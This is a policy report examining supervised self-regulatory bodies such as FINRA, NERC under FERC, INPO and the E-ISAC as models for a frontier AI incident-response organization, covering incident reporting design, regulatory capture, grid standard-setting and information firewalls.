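# Supervised Self-Regulatory Organizations Such as NERC and FINRA as Templates for Frontier AI Incident Response

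## What a supervised self-regulatory organization is and what an AI incident body would do

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for the industry's firms. It is a supervised SRO if a government agency, the supervisor, must approve or can review its rules and penalties, and usually its budget. The United States has used supervised SROs since the 1930s. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does similar work for the high-voltage grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In 2026 Google, its DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, and reportedly US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a body of this kind for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable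 general-purpose AI models.

Those proposals mostly concern the standards a model should meet before its release, but prevention will sometimes fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats some frontier AI incidents as expected even with safeguards in place, and compares shared reporting of them to rival aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. According to the paper, AI laboratories have "no established channels for coordinating responses to emerging risks". The sample is small, and several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services,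 a conflict of interest they disclose.

### The parts of a supervised SRO

Congress creates nearly all of these bodies by statute, as Hammond (2016) explains in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*. A firm must belong to the SRO to do the regulated business, and the SRO can admit and expel firms. Expulsion is arguably its heaviest penalty, provided the expelled firm has no rival body to join. Members fund the SRO, often through dues and fees, and a compulsory charge of this sort is called an assessment. The SRO's rules bind members with the force of law, and its staff investigate violations and bring cases.

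The SRO must file its rules with the supervisor, which can approve or reject them, and a firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. In the fullest version, which *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes, the supervisor can also sanction an SRO that neglects enforcement and act directly against a member firm when the SRO does not. Actual powers vary by statute. Some agencies can rewrite an SRO's rule, while others can only send it back (remand it).

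Supervision also keeps the arrangement lawful. Under the US constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation, a private body may exercise regulatory power only if a government agency stays in control. *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication* (Washington, 2025) describes SROs as both private nonprofits and "governmental deputies", a term that implies their authority belongs to the government.

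Congress has tended to choose this form after a crisis, when it wanted a quick solution that the industry would accept. There are better reasons to choose it, since firms usually know their business in more detail than an agency does, and Hammond points out that the big supervisory agencies could not take over the work of their SROs without an extraordinary increase in staff and money.

### From pledge to agency

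A voluntary pledge is the loosest way to restrain an industry. Thomas's earlier essay *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) describes one example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a safety guarantee covering its new releases but later dropped it, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". No outside body had the power to enforce the guarantee.

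A trade association has staff and procedures but no power to compel companies. In AI, the example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. The Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had not joined when Thomas wrote in April 2026, and nothing required it to. He calls the Forum a "proto-SRO" that lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight.

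FINRA has all three, which makes it a supervised SRO. A brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities, and FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar it, though the firm can appeal to the SEC. An ordinary government agency, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is at the far end of the scale. It licenses reactors, inspects them and fines their owners on its own authority.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) falls between an association and a supervised SRO. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Their dues supply most of its budget, which INPO puts at about $110 million in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO evaluates and grades every plant but has no delegated legal power. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's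 auditor, the GAO, found that INPO issues no regulations and works through peer pressure.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Nobody has yet settled what counts as an AI incident. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented there, proposed two categories. In the first, an attacker compromises the AI system, for instance by stealing the model or poisoning its training data. In the second, the AI system causes harm, either because someone misuses it, for example to help make a bioweapon, or because it malfunctions. Cihon works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. NIST and CAISI plan separate guidance for each category.

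In its slides for the same workshop, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three jobs that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, aimed at learning and prevention. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body or other designated authority of a qualifying incident within a set time. Incident response means containing the harm and recovering from it while the incident is still unfolding.

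Suppose a developer discovers that intruders have copied one of its models. Sharing might have prepared the developer, if another laboratory had described the intruders' methods a month before. Reporting means notifying the authority, which the developer must now do. Response means closing the breach and working out what the intruders took. The developer's own engineers do most of that, but an outside body may have to warn other laboratories that the same group could be attacking them too, and coordinate repairs if they all run the same faulty software.

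Mixing these jobs can undermine them. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report or expose them to penalties. The Forum has an interest in this conclusion because it represents the companies that would owe the reports. But Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reach much the same view after examining nine safety-critical industries. They find that few reporting systems manage both to learn from incidents and to hold firms accountable for them, because the two aims call for opposite designs. For example, pilots are less likely to report their own mistakes if they expect to be fined.

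The Forum also wants precise definitions of what companies must report, which is probably in the public interest too. Companies can easily evade vague duties, but they can also evade precise ones that contain a loophole. Some American states required companies to disclose data breaches but exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not disclose breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a finding that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole.

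### What an incident unit needs

An incident unit is the part of a body that receives reports of AI incidents, warns others and coordinates the response. Its most basic need is early reports. The Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has found the root cause, since these produce hasty and unreliable reports. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest avoiding this problem with a short notice soon after discovery, which the company may amend as it investigates. INPO already works roughly like this. For the most urgent events, its members file a tentative record within six INPO business days and, in normal cases, a complete one within 90 days. Six business days would be slow for an intrusion still under way, but an AI incident unit could use the same two-step approach.

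Early warning also depends on reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A unit that heard only about disasters would miss most of what it could learn. Near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, and the Forum would make it voluntary too.

The unit must then understand what it is told. Much of the relevant knowledge about how a company trained and tested a model is proprietary or known only to the people who did the work. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much, which is one of his main arguments for a private body with industry money. At INPO, loaned and liaison employees make up about a third of the technical staff, and those on loan stay for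 18 to 24 months.

Confidentiality is harder to get right because it can keep safety information from the public. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots and other aviation workers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but it handed the running of the system to the space agency NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. INPO also keeps its reports private. The GAO found that about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. In one case, the public got no warning about faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices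 even when INPO has already warned the utilities.

The Frontier Model Forum stresses that receiving a report is different from being able to act on it. To act quickly, an AI incident body needs named people and agreed procedures in place before an incident happens. An SRO's ordinary disciplinary process is too slow for an emergency. Hammond mentions one brokerage case that took nearly four years to get from the first action to a court ruling, which then sent the matter back for more proceedings.

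Finally, somebody must be able to act if the company does not. If a utility is unresponsive, INPO's chief executive can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and INPO can ultimately suspend the utility's membership. INPO cannot order a reactor to shut down, but if a utility fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO undertakes to make sure that the NRC learns of it. An AI incident unit would need either legal power of its own, for example to have a model taken offline, or a quick, direct way to reach an agency that has it.

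### Capture, and the price of being harmless

Capture is what happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. In an ordinary agency it is a malfunction. In an SRO the industry's control is, in Hammond's words, "an intentional design choice", so the practical problem is to keep that control within limits. It can exceed them by several routes:

- **Money:** a firm that supplies a large share of the budget can use that share as leverage over the body's decisions.
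- **Votes:** firms that elect board members or vote on rules can form blocs, and large firms can write rules that squeeze small ones.
- **Staff:** people who come from the regulated companies, and expect to return to them, have reasons to go easy on them.
- **Information:** a body that depends on companies for its facts can judge only what they choose to show it.
- **Weak supervision:** an agency that habitually defers to the SRO leaves the other routes unguarded.

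Hammond finds this last kind of deference among the agencies that supervise SROs, and finds that courts in turn defer to the agencies. Something similar can happen with a body that has no legal power. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was carrying out similar evaluations. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, pointed to the industry's own safety culture to defend plans that included fewer inspections, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

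Taking away a body's power to punish does not reliably solve the reporting problem, although firms and their employees speak more freely to someone who cannot fine them. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system, again with NASA running it and offering confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more forthcoming, given how fiercely they compete and how little they have disclosed about their models and training data. It may also matter that the aviation system, which cannot punish anyone, works alongside a regulator that can, and that reporting gives some protection from the regulator's penalties.

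INPO has had more success with its members than the railroad scheme had. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, and Nieh calls its reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But the utilities are under pressure to cooperate, because they believe that one bad accident could ruin them all and their collective insurer reads INPO's evaluations. Newcomers feel less of this pressure. Camacho found that one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit to INPO's framework.

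So firms may tell more to a body that cannot punish them, or they may ignore it. One answer is to keep two channels. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), another set of slides from the NIST workshop, lists both a mandatory repository under federal oversight and a de-identified channel where engineers could describe failures without fear. NERC both penalizes utilities that break its rules and runs the centre where they share their security incidents.

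## NERC and FERC, how the electricity industry writes and enforces its own rules

NERC writes binding rules for the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid, and most of the people who draft and vote on them work for those companies. FERC, an independent federal commission, must approve each rule before it becomes binding in the United States. This division of work dates from 2005. For almost four decades before that, NERC had rules but no power to enforce them, so the industry has tried both voluntary and compulsory self-regulation.

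### From peer pressure to federal law

On 9 November 1965, a wrongly set relay near Niagara Falls started a chain of failures that left about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States without power. Utilities formed NERC in 1968, following recommendations from the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor. In its early years, NERC relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025). First and Faugust are FERC lawyers, writing in a personal capacity about a system their office helps supervise.

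It was in each utility's interest to watch the others, because a fault on one utility's lines can black out its neighbors and damage their equipment. Most utilities were monopolies with regulated prices and could recover the cost of a safer grid from their customers, plus a profit. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, a 2024 critique of NERC by Macey, Welton and Wiseman, concedes that NERC did "an admirable job" for decades under those conditions.

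Competition weakened these incentives in the 1990s, because a company competing on price cannot simply add the cost of reliability to its bills. In 1997, a NERC-appointed panel recommended giving NERC the power to enforce mandatory standards under federal oversight, and a Department of Energy task force reached much the same view. NERC redesigned itself within about a year, borrowing heavily from the SEC's system of SROs, and led the drafting of legislation. Trade associations from most parts of the industry backed the text, as did the energy trader Enron. Members of Congress included it in several bills, but none became law.

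On 14 August 2003, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost several high-voltage lines when they sagged into overgrown trees. A software fault had silenced the alarms in its control room. The failure spread through eight states and parts of Canada, cut off power to more than 50 million people and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to the blackout, but nobody paid a fine, because the standards were voluntary.

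In August 2005, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. First and Faugust report that the section followed NERC's own draft almost word for word. It has FERC certify a single "electric reliability organization", which must be independent of the industry while giving it fair representation. The organization must also spread its fees equitably, punish violations impartially and give the public a chance to comment. FERC certified NERC in 2006 and approved a first set of 83 standards, which became binding in June 2007.

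The industry had therefore largely written the law that governs it six years before Congress was ready to act. That let Congress move quickly after the blackout. But Macey and colleagues note that the companies had lobbied for a private body while resisting closer federal oversight, which may help explain the limits on FERC's power over NERC.

### How a rule is made

NERC's standard for solar farms, wind farms and batteries shows each step. These plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose settings determine how the plant reacts to a disturbance. In August 2016, a wildfire in California caused brief faults on transmission lines, which made almost 1,200 megawatts (MW) of solar power cut out, although the solar plants were undamaged. The remedy was a "ride-through" standard, PRC-029, which requires such plants to stay connected through short disturbances.

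Anyone can request a new standard, and a committee that the industry elects decides whether to start work on it. FERC can also require new standards. In October 2023, its Order No. 901 directed NERC to file standards for inverter-based plants in three batches, a year apart. A drafting team, mostly engineers from the industry, then writes the text, and NERC publishes it for comment.

The next step is a ballot, in which voters are divided into ten segments: transmission owners, regional grid operators, utilities that supply customers, utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines, generators, power marketers, large users, small users, government bodies, and NERC's regional bodies. A corporate group gets only one vote in each segment, no matter how many subsidiaries it registers (NERC, 2026).

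A ballot is valid if at least 75% of the registered voters for that standard respond, with abstentions counting toward this quorum. The standard passes with two-thirds of the weighted vote. To find the weighted vote, NERC takes the share of "yes" votes within each segment and then averages the segments. A segment with ten or more votes has a weight of 1, and a smaller one has a weight of 0.1 for each vote. In symbols, if segment *s* has weight *w* and casts *y* votes in favor and *n* against:

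approval = Σ *w* · *y*/(*y* + *n*) ÷ Σ *w*, and the standard needs at least 2/3.

In a hypothetical ballot with only three segments, transmission owners vote 60 to 40 in favor, generators split 40 to 40, and five small users all vote in favor. The weighted result is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2.5, or 64%, just short of approval. The five small users make up less than 3% of the voters but have a fifth of the weight.

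This method keeps large groups from outvoting small ones through numbers alone. Still, six of the ten segments consist of utilities, grid operators and power companies, and the segments for small users and government bodies usually cast few votes. If all ten segments had full weight, those six could not pass a standard on their own, but four of them could block one.

If the ballot succeeds, NERC's trustees adopt or reject the standard without editing it. FERC then approves or remands the standard based on whether it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. By law, FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition.

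FERC approved the first version of the ride-through standard on 24 July 2025, nearly nine years after the California fire. NERC put a revised version to a vote in July 2026, and it passed with 88.12% approval, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary* (2026). The council voted against the revision.

### When the industry votes no

FERC wanted the ride-through standard by 4 November 2024, but the industry voted down the early drafts that year, and the standard nearly missed the deadline. FERC could not write the standard itself. Under section 215(d)(5), it can order NERC to submit a standard that "addresses a specific matter" and set a deadline. If FERC dislikes the result, it can remand the standard and wait for another. The SEC has more power over FINRA, because it can amend an SRO's rules itself.

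In 2010, FERC objected that NERC's procedures allowed an industry ballot to defeat a FERC order. NERC responded by adding Section 321 to its Rules of Procedure. If voters reject a standard that a regulator has ordered, NERC's trustees can now call a public technical conference and a second ballot. They may adopt the standard if it wins 60% on that ballot instead of the usual two-thirds. If it gets less than 60%, they can have a standard prepared and send it to FERC without the industry's approval.

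The trustees first invoked Section 321 in August 2024, for the ride-through standard. NERC held a conference and revised the draft, which passed the next ballot. The trustees went further with a standard on protecting power plants from cold weather, sending it to FERC without ballot approval, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard*.

So the industry has lost its veto over standards that FERC orders, but it can still veto those that NERC initiates itself. FERC therefore has a large say in which problems NERC must solve. FERC also reviews NERC's performance every five years and could withdraw its certification, but it could hardly threaten to do so in an ordinary dispute because no other body is ready to take over.

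### Trustees, regional bodies and penalties

In June 2026, NERC's board consisted of its president, Jim Robb, and 11 independent trustees. That month's agenda, in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), included a proposal to cut the board from 12 trustees to 11. An independent trustee cannot work for a member company or have a financial interest in the board's decisions. A committee representing the industry, consumers and state governments elects the trustees.

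To count as independent, a trustee must have no current business ties to the industry, but may have worked in it before. Jim Piro used to run the utility Portland General Electric, Kenneth DeFontes ran Baltimore Gas and Electric, and Susan Kelly led the trade association for publicly owned utilities. Their experience helps the board judge technical rules, but it also means that some trustees share the habits of thought of the companies they oversee, which a ban on financial ties can't do much to change.

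NERC delegates most of the day-to-day monitoring and enforcement to six regional bodies: MRO in the Midwest, NPCC in the Northeast, ReliabilityFirst from New Jersey to the Great Lakes, SERC in the Southeast, Texas RE, and WECC in the West. At least every three years, their staff audit the companies that run the grid from minute to minute. They audit other companies according to the risk each poses. They also make spot checks and investigate complaints, but companies themselves report most of the violations that are found.

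The regional body then settles with the company or rules against it. NERC reviews the penalty and files it with FERC. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to examine it or the company appeals. FERC can also enforce a standard on its own. Congress set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $1.58 million by 2025.

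Actual penalties are usually far below this ceiling. In January 2019, NERC filed a $10 million penalty against a utility for 127 violations of its security standards, by far the largest penalty under those standards at the time. NERC withheld the company's name, saying that attackers could use the details, but reporters identified it as Duke Energy. The penalty would have been small for Duke, which had more than $20 billion in annual revenue. Florida Power & Light had paid more, $25 million, in a 2009 settlement after FERC and NERC jointly investigated a blackout in Florida.

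Enforcement has become gentler over time, at least for minor breaches. First and Faugust describe a shift from rigid rules to judging each violation by its risk. In the early years, even a trivial violation required a long file. Regional staff can now let a company fix a low-risk problem without a penalty, which leaves them more time for serious cases and gives companies less reason to hide small violations. But this discretion also makes it harder to recognize when a regional body is being lenient. First and Faugust note that FERC accepted the simpler procedures but insisted on openness and similar treatment across regions.

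The companies' own engineers also report threats and incidents to the E-ISAC, which is part of NERC but has a separate management.

### Who pays

NERC and the regional bodies get most of their money from assessments on the utilities that supply customers. Each utility pays in proportion to the electricity its customers use and passes the cost on to them, so a very large electricity user bears a large share. The aluminum producer Alcoa challenged FERC's approval of this method, but a federal appeals court sided with FERC in 2009.

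The latest budgets that FERC is known to have accepted are for 2026. WECC announced that FERC had accepted them for NERC and all six regional bodies on 30 October 2025. NERC's own budget has exceeded $100 million a year since 2023, and each regional body adds its own. MRO, for instance, is charging $26.2 million in assessments for 2026. MRO's *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment* (2026) proposed $26.7 million for 2027, with a plan to draw $1.6 million from reserves to limit the increase.

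MRO publishes a draft of its regional budget for comment, and its board votes on it in June. NERC's trustees vote on it in August and file it with FERC, which normally decides in October or November, so FERC can question the plan before the money is spent. The companies can object at each stage, but they can't withhold payment from a body whose decisions they dislike.

Fines normally reduce the following year's assessments, so a regional body does not gain financially from fining more companies. FERC allowed an exception to the rules on penalty money when it accepted the 2026 budgets, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver*.

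### Does NERC protect the incumbents?

Macey and colleagues think the case for letting the industry regulate itself has mostly collapsed. That case rested on the utilities' expertise, clear responsibility for failures, and interests shared with the public. They accept that the utilities still have considerable expertise, but it is strongest for traditional power plants, especially baseload plants, which run almost constantly. It is weaker for batteries, customers who cut their demand on request, and other newer ways of keeping the grid stable. Competition has also made it harder to know whom to blame for a blackout, and the owners of older plants have much to lose from the move to renewable energy.

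Macey and colleagues find signs of this bias in NERC's priorities. NERC has concentrated on keeping enough "firm" capacity, meaning plants available at any time of year, and on strengthening large facilities, with less attention to local grids that have their own solar power and batteries or to stronger transmission links between regions. In its 2021 report on the state of the grid, NERC acknowledged a need for more flexible resources as conventional plants retire, but did not mention any new standards to provide them. Macey and colleagues also argue that outdated NERC standards support electricity-market rules that favor fossil fuels over renewables.

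This evidence suggests capture but doesn't prove it. An engineer with no stake in a gas plant might also worry about firm capacity on a windless winter night, and the three authors themselves call such concerns important. Part of their disagreement with NERC is over energy policy. Their stronger point is structural. If the people who draft and vote on standards mostly come from established companies, the problems those companies know best will tend to get attention first.

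Cold weather is the most serious example of delay that Macey and colleagues give. In February 2011, freezing temperatures disabled power plants in Texas and the Southwest, and federal investigators recommended better winter protection. NERC issued voluntary guidance. It later explained how equipment had failed in a 2014 cold snap, but grid operators in Texas ignored its recommendations, according to press reports that Macey and colleagues cite. Another cold spell in 2018 led to more recommendations, and NERC began work on binding standards.

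Those standards were still unfinished when a winter storm struck Texas and neighboring states in February 2021. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC. NERC filed the standards after the storm, and FERC approved them that August. In November, a joint investigation recommended tightening them further. NERC was not solely to blame, because many plants failed for lack of gas and it has no authority over gas wells or pipelines. But it took ten years after the first clear warning for any binding rule to be approved.

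First and Faugust give a more favorable account. They examine two decades of FERC decisions on who must follow the standards, how NERC writes them and how it enforces them. They conclude that FERC kept real control, including the power to demand changes, while letting NERC adapt its methods. They cite the recent standards on extreme weather and inverters as evidence that the model can respond to new problems.

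The two accounts can both be largely right because they apply different tests. First and Faugust mainly ask whether the supervisor stayed in charge, and Order No. 901 supports them, since FERC chose the subject, set three deadlines and got the standards it ordered. Macey and colleagues ask whether the rules arrived in time and served the public, and the cold-weather rules plainly failed that test. First and Faugust also work for FERC, which is a reason for caution about their assessment of its record.

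NERC took two years to prepare the second batch of standards under Order No. 901, and FERC then reviewed them in under four months. NERC's trustees adopted the standards on 31 October 2025, as the American Public Power Association reported, and NERC filed them four days later, on the deadline. FERC (2026) had approved them by late February. The ballot does not explain all of NERC's two years, because some of that time went into difficult engineering and NERC also had other batches to write.

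NERC seems to agree that its process needs to be quicker. In February 2026, its trustees accepted a task force's recommendations for modernizing the process, as reported in RTO Insider's *NERC Board Accepts MSPPTF Recommendations* (2026).

### The data-centre rules of 2026

NERC has a newer problem with data centres, which can disconnect suddenly as the solar plants did, but remove demand from the grid rather than supply. When the voltage dips, a data centre may switch to backup power to protect its computers. If many do so at once, the grid has far more electricity than its remaining customers are using, which can destabilize it. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid together after a fault on a transmission line, removing about 1,500 MW of demand.

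NERC had been analyzing such events since 2022, but it had little direct authority over the data centres because its standards bind only the kinds of companies on its register, which did not include data-centre owners. It began by sending warnings to the companies it did oversee. In September 2025 it issued an alert asking about their practices, and the answers suggested that computing demand was growing very rapidly and that there were serious gaps in how utilities prepared for it.

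On 16 April 2026, NERC's trustees approved a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, for publication on or about 4 May. The alert told transmission owners, grid operators and planners which "essential actions" to take when modeling, testing, connecting and monitoring large computing loads. Recipients had to report what they had done, but an alert does not carry the penalties of a standard. NERC intended the alert as an interim measure while it wrote binding rules and changed its register to include data centres (NERC, 2026).

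NERC was already working on those rules. On 1 April, it had proposed to register any computing site that drew at least 20 MW, connected at 60 kilovolts (kV) or more and had over 1 MW of computer equipment (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). It had also told FERC that it would file a first set of standards by the end of the year.

FERC made that target compulsory on 16 July. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the commissioners ordered NERC to file the standards by 31 December 2026 and said they expected the changes to its register by the same date. They praised NERC's work but wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give. NERC had proposed that date, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) points out, so the order did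 not speed up the official schedule. However, from then on the trustees could have used Section 321 to overcome a failed ballot.

Six days later, the grid in Northern Virginia lost 3,800 MW of demand, more than twice the loss of July 2024. PJM, which operates the grid there, called it the largest such event in its history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). PJM began to consider its own ride-through requirements.

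In August, NERC published three draft standards for computing loads and revisions to two existing standards on connecting facilities to the grid. The new standards cover connection studies and modeling data, communication with grid operators, and equipment for protection and for recording disturbances. This first phase leaves out technical specifics that are still evolving, according to *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by the Texas grid operator. After comments on its original plan, NERC split the proposed new category of company into owners and operators of computing loads, so that each would have its own duties (NERC, 2026).

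Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the standards had passed their final ballot by 15 October. They would now apply only to loads of at least 50 MW and 100 kV, well above the thresholds NERC had proposed in April. The higher threshold exempts smaller sites and lets NERC concentrate on the largest. It may also leave a gap, because the data centres that disconnected in July 2024 averaged about 25 MW each, and many small sites that react in the same way can do as much damage as one large site. The size of the gap will depend partly on whether several buildings behind one grid connection count as a single load.

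NERC developed these standards quickly compared with its past work. In June, it expected to submit them to its trustees in December (*Large Loads Action Plan*, 2026), but it filed its proposal with FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). That was about nine months after the formal request for the standards in February, and 28 months after the first large disconnection in Virginia. The solar ride-through standard took more than eight years to get from the California fire to the same stage.

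The comparison is somewhat too favourable to NERC. It postponed some of the hardest technical details, and most of the voters were utilities and power companies, while many of the new duties fall on data-centre owners. An industry may agree more readily to rules for its customers than for itself. Data-centre companies have some say but remain a small minority of the voters. A Google representative holds a seat for large electricity users on NERC's main technical committee, and Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* urged developers to take part in the process.

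In early December 2026, the proposal was pending before FERC. NERC must give FERC a plan for the second phase by 1 March 2027. Until the new standards take effect, the May alert remains NERC's main tool. NERC addressed it to the utilities that serve the data centres, not to the data centres.

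## The E-ISAC, an incident-sharing centre inside an enforcement body

The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) collects reports of cyber and physical attacks on the North American grid and warns other companies about them. NERC runs it and also enforces the security standards that a utility may have broken if an attacker got in. A utility that reports an intrusion may therefore be giving evidence against itself to a department of its enforcer. NERC addresses this with an information firewall, a rule that bars staff who receive incident reports from passing them to staff who punish violations.

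This conflict was unplanned, since NERC opened its information-sharing centre before it could fine anyone. In 1998 the Clinton administration encouraged critical industries to set up centres for sharing information about threats, and NERC opened the electricity industry's centre the next year. FERC approved NERC's first cybersecurity standards only in 2008 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2014). NERC's trustees adopted the firewall policy in March 2013, about five years after the standards that made it necessary, and the first code of conduct based on it dates from May 2014.

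### What the centre does

Members can report incidents to the E-ISAC by phoning a 24-hour watch desk, sending an email, or posting on a secure portal. The E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* lists what they should report, including phishing emails, scans of a company's network, odd login attempts, drones near substations, strangers photographing equipment, cut wires and bullet damage. Most items on the list fall well short of a successful attack, and many are near misses. The E-ISAC also asks members to report early, even with incomplete facts, and to correct the details later.

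Some of the E-ISAC's services gather information without waiting for a report. The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which the E-ISAC runs with the Department of Energy, places devices on companies' office networks and has analysts search the traffic for known attackers. Oil and gas companies can join too. VISOR uses public search tools to find members' poorly protected equipment that is visible from the internet, and E-ISAC analysts check the results before sending them to the member. Under a third program, companies send spreadsheets of their physical security incidents every week or month and get back a comparison with their peers.

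These programs give companies a practical reason to share data, since those that contribute learn about their own weak points. The E-ISAC sends warnings through the portal and an automated feed called ESSIX, which members can connect directly to their security software. It cannot order a utility to act on the warnings.

Every two years the E-ISAC also runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and government agencies respond to a simulated attack on the grid. Staff practise at their own sites while senior executives and officials work through the larger decisions. About 15,000 people from some 250 organizations took part in November 2023. An AI incident unit could use similar exercises to test its procedures and contacts before its first emergency.

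CSC 2.0 (2023), a voluntary group that continues the work of a cybersecurity commission created by Congress, interviewed government and industry experts about how well federal agencies and companies cooperate on security. The industry experts rated the E-ISAC among the best centres of its kind. CSC 2.0 also reported the most serious criticism of the centre's place inside NERC.

### Who pays and who steers

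E-ISAC membership is free, whereas most other industries' sharing centres, including the one for oil and gas, charge a fee. CSC 2.0 points out that this keeps the E-ISAC open to small utilities that could not afford one. The main exception is CRISP, which its participants pay for. Companies that NERC does not regulate can also send in reports.

NERC funds the rest mostly from its assessments, so a utility pays for the centre whether or not it shares anything. A centre funded by voluntary dues would have to worry more about upsetting its largest members. The E-ISAC has several dozen staff and has taken up roughly a third of NERC's budget in recent years.

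The cost is becoming a point of dispute, though. In July 2026 comments on NERC's draft budget, the American Public Power Association (2026) and two other groups representing publicly owned utilities calculated that NERC's assessments would reach $153 million by 2029, nearly double the $78 million of 2022. These figures cover all of NERC's work, but the groups named threat intelligence and AI security as particular areas where NERC might be duplicating federal spending. They asked NERC to tie major investments to measurable results, and did not object to paying more where security required it.

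Utility executives have a formal role in guiding the centre. In 2015, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which utility chief executives work with the government on security, reviewed the E-ISAC and set up a Member Executive Committee. The committee has 11 seats and advises on the centre's strategy, budget, staffing and policies for handling confidential information. When NERC described it in 2020, two utility chief executives chaired it, and most of the other members were heads of security or information technology at member companies.

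In January 2020, FERC asked what this committee had the power to approve. NERC replied in its *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation in Response to* (2020) that the committee could endorse a plan or budget, but only NERC's trustees could approve one. NERC conceded that an earlier budget filing had used the wrong word in saying the committee "approved" the centre's long-term plan. It also told FERC that its trustees and managers gave the committee's advice significant weight, so the difference between endorsing and approving may be small in practice.

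This influence is less troubling than the industry's votes on standards, because the E-ISAC makes no rules and would be of little use if its members distrusted it. The influence could still do harm if executives favoured secrecy when the public or the people who write the rules needed to know.

### The information firewall

Under the 2013 policy, E-ISAC staff may not tell enforcement staff about possible violations they come across in their work, and enforcement staff may not seek or obtain such information from the E-ISAC. Both bans cover indirect contact, so passing the information through a colleague in a third department would also be a breach.

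NERC's *Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center Code of Conduct* sets rules for applying these principles. In the September 2020 version, which NERC has since revised, enforcement staff also includes the compliance and enforcement staff of the regional bodies, which do most of the auditing.

The Code centres on "Protected Information", information that a company gives the E-ISAC voluntarily and that no other NERC department receives. It is "attributed" if it contains the name of the reporting company or another company, or the location of a threatened facility. It is "unattributed" if the company left those details out or the E-ISAC removed them.

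A company can lose this protection by accident. Reports that a law or standard requires do not count as Protected Information, and neither does anything the company sends to another NERC department at the same time. If a utility copied its E-ISAC report to NERC's engineers, the Code's strictest rules would not cover the report, though NERC's general confidentiality policies still would.

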